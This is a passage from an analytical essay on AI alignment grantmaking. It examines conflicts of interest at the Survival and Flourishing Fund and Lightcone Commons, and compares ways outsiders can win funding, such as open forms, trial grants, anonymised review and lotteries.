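The amounts are consistent with the 2021 rule. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, while the two Recommenders sat on the Main Track, and any of the Main Track's four other members could have provided its $46,000. But the fund published totals by track, not by person, so the figures can't prove that the two withdrew. Either of them could settle the question by publishing their own valuations, which the fund allows if they protect colleagues who want to stay anonymous.

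The fund would also pay $1,392,000 of MIRI's recommended grant only if MIRI raised the same amount from other donors. The remaining $215,000 was a speculation grant. The matching condition is a useful check on a conflicted panel, provided the other donors judge MIRI for themselves.

A less obvious tie involves the Eisenstat Research Program. MIRI and another charity would each receive half of the program's $593,000 on its behalf, and the Main Track recommended $251,000 of that total. Evaluators could reasonably have allowed this, since MIRI would be receiving money for somebody else's project rather than being paid to do the work. The announcement does not indicate whether they treated it as a conflict.

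Recusal could also distort the mean recommender's calculation. If the software counts a recused Recommender's valuation as zero, two recusals out of twelve would make MIRI's average a sixth lower than it should be. If it leaves those valuations out, recusal does not lower the average. The mean recommender gave MIRI nothing, and the announcement did not specify which method the software used.

Recusal also cannot stop Recommenders from thinking well of a colleague's organisation. Recommenders discussed and adjusted their valuations during the 2025 round, so those judging MIRI were working with two of its leaders. Members of the Swedish council were similarly judging their colleagues' contacts. A stricter fund could keep applicants' staff off the panel for the whole round and ask them only for written reviews. In the 2025 round, the fund would then have lost two Recommenders' opinions on more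 than 80 other applications.

A funder may have ties too. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic and DeepMind, and a forum commenter said this is why he appoints others to make the decisions. Delegating makes him less involved in individual grants, but he still chooses the Recommenders and how much money to send through each.

### Fees and friends at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons launched in 2026 without announcing a rule on evaluators' ties to applicants, and nobody there can veto another person's grant. Its evaluators include Soares, now listed as MIRI's president, and Habryka, who runs the platform. The published rules would not stop either from ranking his own organisation first.

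The platform relies instead on funders to notice conflicts of interest. By default, every funder and evaluator can see each evaluator's funding order, and funders can refuse to fund particular kinds of recipient. Showing the rankings to funders is a stronger form of disclosure than showing them to the public, because funders can move their money. However, evaluators do not have to explain their rankings, and they can restrict who reads any explanations they write. A funder who has brought a trusted evaluator may spend only two or three hours on the final decision, which leaves little time to check who knows whom.

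Direct grantors, who can give money away at once, may face even less scrutiny than evaluators in a funding round. The funder decides whether to review each grant personally, have Lightcone's staff go through a simple checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. Under the last option, a grantor's friend could receive the money before anyone else looked at the grant, whereas an evaluator's friend would still need a funder willing to pay.

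Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. Because their percentage is the same whichever project is funded, the fee gives evaluators no reason to favor a friend's project. But it rewards them for attracting more money, which may discourage them from advising a funder to hold some back.

The fees created a problem for the LTFF's remaining money because Habryka and Parikh were both LTFF managers and evaluators on the platform, and Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, would collect the platform's share. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, EA Funds announced that Lightcone would waive both fees on the LTFF's contribution. The waiver was worth about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million the LTFF was expected to put into the first round.

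A commenter welcomed the waiver but said conflicts of interest are more about where the money goes than about fees. The commenter expected many recipients in such a small field to be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them, and thought this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

The waiver gives the managers less reason to favour Habryka's platform over other ways of spending the money, but it does not affect which applicants they favour once the money is there. The platform could address this fairly easily by having evaluators mark each recommendation that involves a close friend, a housemate, a colleague or their own employer. The software could then let each funder choose how much weight to give those recommendations, such as half. Habryka thought this kind of discount was too complicated for the LTFF in 2020.

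## How an outsider can get funded

Conflict-of-interest rules do little for applicants who have no friends or colleagues among the evaluators. These applicants must first get a funder to read their application, then convince a reader who has nobody to ask about them. Most routes to funding for outsiders make the first step easier. Fewer help with the second, which is even harder when the idea is unconventional.

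### Open applications

Applicants could use the LTFF's online form without an introduction. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. It quickly rejected about a quarter of applications and accepted half of the rest, for an overall acceptance rate of 37%. But this period included 2022, when the fund's bar was unusually low, and its managers thought nearly all their grantees already belonged to the surrounding community.

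ACX Grants, a programme that Scott Alexander runs through his blog, also takes applications from strangers on many subjects besides AI, but some fail because he can't find anyone able to vouch for the applicants or judge their work. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 grants from 654 applications, a rate of 6%. Alexander wrote that he had turned down many great ideas, sometimes because he had complicated conflicts of interest or not enough money, and sometimes because he could not evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable. In *ACX Grants Results 2024*, he told unsuccessful applicants that sometimes he "couldn't find the right evaluator to confirm that you were legit". He also passed over several AI alignment proposals in that round that he could not fully evaluate.

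The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026 as the LTFF closed, has the newest open application form. Individuals, new organisations and established organisations with a new idea can apply at any time, mainly for technical safety, governance and work that supports them. Grants will typically be below $150,000. EA Funds said that whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first $25,000, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small.

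EA Funds also defends the open form as a way to find odd ideas. A funder that decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it will miss ideas it hadn't thought of. EA Funds expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for.

The fund started with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. If it received as many applications as the LTFF did in the year to March 2023, it would accept fewer than 5% of them even with 40 grants. Unless the fund raises much more, its bar will be high, which hurts applicants its grantmakers don't know the most.

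The new fund has full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation and worked in venture capital, and he was hiring a second grantmaker who would know the field well enough to have independent views. The LTFF's part-time managers had said they could not spare the five to ten hours it took to investigate an applicant they didn't know. Lundin's team should be able to, at least for the more promising applicants. It is less certain that they will see the point of a strange proposal. Parikh, who is now an adviser to the fund, doubted that full-time grantmakers in general would.

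EA Funds promised the first quarterly report by the end of 2026 and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports. It plans to break down the grants by cause area and size and to explain a representative selection. It did not mention counting how many grantees were unknown to the fund's staff. That count would be easy to add, and outsiders could learn more about their chances from it than from the breakdowns by cause area or size.

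### Admission by one approved person

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also has an open form, but an application normally needs a speculation grant to enter the main round. The form requests one automatically. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the people who can approve it, called Speculators.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure leaves out applications that were never evaluated, so it does not show an applicant's chance of getting a grant. For example, if 600 groups apply, Speculators approve 200, and Recommenders add ten more, then 200 of the 210 evaluated applications (95%) have a speculation grant, although two-thirds of applicants were refused one. The fund does not give the share of applicants who are refused.

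Recommenders can override the default by "whitelisting" an application, but the fund says this is rare. When Habryka described speculation grants as a requirement, someone involved in running the rounds corrected him. Habryka softened his wording but said he still would not feel comfortable telling applicants that the grant was optional in any meaningful way. He is surely right about applicants the Recommenders don't know, because a Recommender who is short of time has no reason to search the refused applications for an unfamiliar name.

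Needing only one Speculator's approval should help unconventional proposals, since the other Speculators cannot veto them, but how much it helps depends on how many Speculators read the application. Suppose each Speculator has a 5% chance of liking a strange proposal. If two read it, the chance that at least one approves is about 10%, and if ten read it, the chance is about 40%. An applicant who knows a few Speculators can ask them to read the proposal, but a stranger often cannot, because Speculators may stay anonymous and only some have published their names or contact details.

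Independent researchers also need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive and administer the grant, because the fund cannot recommend money to an individual without one. They must have the agreement in place before applying, so an unaffiliated newcomer first has to persuade a charity to sponsor them.

Those who do get in compete in a crowded round. In 2026, about 200 applications remained after the fund had filtered out those without an initial endorsement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He would have been happy to see his choices receive far more money than the round had. Recommenders had to skim every admitted application, but applicants Mowshowitz already knew needed much less of his time than new ones.

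Lightcone Commons no longer requires a speculation grant, and its *Apply for funding* page says applying takes a few minutes. Individuals can apply without a sponsor, because the platform will provide one if their work counts as charitable. Applicants can live almost anywhere, though Habryka warned that he had found it nearly impossible to send money to Russia or India. India is a large exclusion for a field that wants technical talent.

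Habryka removed the barrier to entering a funding round, but also the guarantee that evaluators would consider every application in it. Lightcone has a team that screens every application, but evaluators can ignore any they like. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, planned by default to leave out anything outside his core interests. He regards this as an improvement, and for a specialist it probably is. But a proposal outside every evaluator's speciality could enter the round and get no further consideration. Strangers are more likely to get into a round at Lightcone Commons than at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but also more likely to be overlooked once they are in it.

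The platform's evaluators can also recommend groups that never applied. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that the organisers find evaluators partly through years of running LessWrong and other meeting places for researchers. Evaluators found this way might know of a promising group that had not thought of applying, but they will mostly hear about groups that people in those places talk about. By mid-November 2026 the platform had decided the grants in its first round. As with the older lists of grantees, readers can tell from the results how strangers fared only if they also learn who was refused.

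Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had faced the same tension in an earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* told applicants to spend only one or two hours on the form and offered weekly sessions where people could get help with it. Lightcone chose about five evaluators for their "general reasoning ability and networks including applicants/references", so knowing the applicants counted as a qualification. Habryka later said that the programme had paid five evaluators $20,000 each and taken roughly eight months of staff time. When evaluation takes that much money and staff time, a funder has a strong incentive to hire people who already know whom to ask.

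### Evaluators from other networks

A funder could instead recruit evaluators who know different people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried this in 2026 with three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected each round to distribute $2 million to $4 million. Each round had its own Recommenders, chosen for their background in the subject, and the organisers hoped to reach initiatives that earlier rounds had not supported. The fund expected to announce the recommendations by the end of November.

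This should help outsiders to the fund's community who work on those subjects. It does much less for an unknown alignment researcher, whose application goes to the main round. That person would benefit more from alignment evaluators who teach at universities in countries where the funders have few contacts, or who work in neighbouring sciences. Regrantors could also help if funders gave budgets to people with unusual contacts. Manifund's largest grants from regrantors went mostly to established teams or to people the regrantor knew well, so regranting widens access only as far as regrantors' networks differ from the funders'.

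A specialist with a small budget may be the easiest evaluator for a stranger to reach. Max Harms runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. He publishes an email address and invites people to send him work he should know about. He was also planning to make very small grants to corrigibility projects through Lightcone Commons. An applicant to such a fund needs to interest one person who has read widely on a narrow subject. If Harms is not interested, though, no colleague at the fund can overrule him.

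### Calls that judge the plan

Under project review, an outsider has to show a sound plan and the means to carry it out. That usually favours people with university posts, who may be unknown to the alignment community but have laboratories, administrators and publications. The UK AI Security Institute's £15 million programme seems to have attracted many such people, and the main obstacle for them was its budget, which covered only half the projects it wanted to fund.

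A call for proposals can also make applying less work. Applications to Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for technical safety proposals began with an expression of interest of at most 300 words. This lets a newcomer find out whether to write a full proposal before spending much time on it, and gives the funder less to read.

The call covered 21 research areas, so anyone working in one of them could tell, without inside contacts, that the funder wanted their kind of work. A list of topics is therefore one of the most helpful things a funder can publish for outsiders. It helps less with unconventional ideas because, as EA Funds noted, the people who write the list include only what they have already thought of.

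The list of topics can also reflect what a funder's partners want. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained that the acceptable topics for the Laude Institute's Moonshots initiative, a programme outside alignment, leaned towards research that industry prefers. A venture capitalist and technology founder started the institute, and the US National Science Foundation contributed $17.25 million to the initiative. Bak-Coleman is a determined critic of the US government's current science reforms, so he was not a neutral reader of the scheme, but his point applies to any call with a list of topics. An alignment call paid for by AI companies could be completely open to strangers and still leave out research that embarrasses the companies.

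### Published work as an introduction

Someone who cannot get a reference can publish something for evaluators to read. In September 2026, Harms chose prizewinners by reading their published work. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 in prizes, on top of $27,000 he had given out in July. He rewarded work from the past few years and passed over seven well-known contributors, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, because he preferred to use a modest sum on people who had not already "made it". One $14,000 prize went to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that accept later changes.

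Harms judged finished work, which is easier to assess than a promise, and treated fame as a reason not to award a prize. The prizes are therefore one of the few cases in alignment of a funder deliberately favouring less established researchers. But about two dozen researchers shared the $75,000, roughly $3,000 each, and they had to do the work first, which is much easier for people with a salary or savings. Harms also described the choices as one person's perspective, and he hoped to make the prizes regular and large enough for researchers to plan around.

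Anyone can write on a forum, and it takes less work than writing a research paper, but it makes similar demands. A newcomer who spends two evenings a week on posts for six months puts in about 150 hours, far more than the one or two hours that Lightspeed Grants asked for. The posts have to be in good English and interest readers who already share many assumptions. A critic of those assumptions may have to write better than a supporter to get the same attention. Forum writing also doesn't supply references, and one of the admired forum writers of 2019 still lacked them.

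Every later evaluator can read a published piece, whereas a good private conversation helps only with the person who took part. An outsider who will apply to several funders may well gain more from 150 hours of writing for publication than from 150 hours of applications.

### Trial grants, hidden names and lotteries

Funders can also learn about strangers by paying them for a short trial. In the Moonshots programme, a committee gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months they compete for a $10 million award. Bak-Coleman compared it to a startup accelerator, complete with a "Demo Day". At these prices, only teams that have already impressed the committee get a trial, so the funder learns little about unknown people.

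Small trial grants could get many more outsiders funded than direct funding does. In the illustration of acquaintances and strangers, suppose 900 strangers apply and the funding bar is 60. Under direct funding, about 20 of them clear it. If the fund instead gave the most promising quarter $5,000 each for a few weeks' work, then judged that work as accurately as it would judge an acquaintance's, about 62 would earn a full grant. But the 225 trials would cost $1.1 million, more than the Transformative AI Fund's starting budget. The fund may also learn much less about a researcher in a few weeks than the illustration assumes.

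An unfamiliar approach often has nothing to show in its first months, so a fund that expects results from a trial will steer people towards familiar work. The fund could instead judge how the researcher reasoned and responded to difficulties, but that would again rely on an evaluator's opinion of the researcher.

Hiding applicants' names is easy and removes one kind of bias, the penalty for being unknown that appeared in the finance experiment. Denmark's Villum Foundation reviews applications to its Experiment programme without names. A fund could hide names in the first stage and reveal them later to check for fraud and other dangers.

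In the illustration, suppose only the best quarter of anonymous plans reach a second stage, where the evaluator sees the names. The share of acquaintances who get a grant falls from 13% to 7%, because the first stage rejects some whom the evaluator would have recognised as good. The share of strangers who get one stays at 2%, because the evaluator knows no more about them than before. Strangers gain only if the fund uses the money it saves to lower its bar, or if their names had been counting against them. Anonymity may also be hard to maintain in alignment. An evaluator who reads LessWrong would probably recognise a plan to test natural abstractions as Wentworth's or a close collaborator's.

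In a partial lottery, evaluators remove the weak applications and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. A lottery spares evaluators from arguing over small differences, and the draw itself can't favour anyone, though a biased evaluator can still decide who enters it.

The drawback of a lottery is that it ignores whatever the evaluators know. If the fund in the illustration drew its 20 strangers at random from the best quarter, their average quality would be about 56, below the bar, instead of 62. A lottery is most attractive where evaluators' rankings of decent applications are close to guesswork. That may be true of some alignment research, but evaluators who believed it would also have to doubt their choices among their friends' applications.

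### Strangers and odd ideas compared

The table uses the illustration to compare these methods on both charges. An excellent stranger, of true quality 70, submits either a conventional plan or an equally good one so odd that evaluators mark it down by 15 points. The table shows the stranger's chance of a full grant in each case, and the share of all strangers with conventional plans whom the fund would have to pay for.

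| How the fund decides | Excellent stranger, conventional plan | Excellent stranger, odd plan | Share of all strangers funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator reads an application | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| One evaluator reads finished work (noise 100 instead of 300) | 50% | 7% | 8% |
| A trial grant for the best quarter, then a judgement of the results | 60% | 2% | 7% |
| A lottery among the best quarter | 6% | 3% | 2% |
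| Five evaluators, any of whom can fund alone | 48% | 20% | 10% |

The last row assumes that one of the five evaluators does not mark the odd plan down. If all five do, the plan's chance falls from 20% to 10%, which is still higher than in any other row. Trials would do better than the table shows if good results removed the evaluators' doubts, raising the odd plan's chance to 29%. But only a fund willing to pay for work it found strange would see those results.

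Funders can best answer the charge that reputation-based funding entrenches insiders by getting better information about strangers, from a trial or finished work. This hardly helps someone whose idea the evaluators dislike. Defenders of the S-process argue that odd ideas need several evaluators who can each fund a project alone. The lottery barely improves the chances of such ideas.

Each of these methods takes money or time. With five evaluators, the fund pays for five readings of every application and, if its bar for funding stays the same, makes more than four times as many grants to strangers as it would with one. If the evaluators divide the applications to save time, as Lightcone Commons allows, a stranger with an odd idea may again have only one reader, or none.

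The last row's figures also would not hold if five evaluators had similar opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators differ about causes, and *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* lists fertility, forecasting and mathematics research among the smaller ones they supported. But this is weak evidence about whether any of them would back an unknown person with an odd approach to alignment.

The fund could do much to help such a person at little expense. It could publish the share of applicants Speculators turn down, and make sure that several Speculators read each application from someone none of them knows. It could also give every Recommender a small budget reserved for first-time applicants, so that Recommenders could support a stranger without taking money from a group they already trust. Three of the twelve Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round chose to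 stay anonymous, so a stranger could have written only to the other nine.
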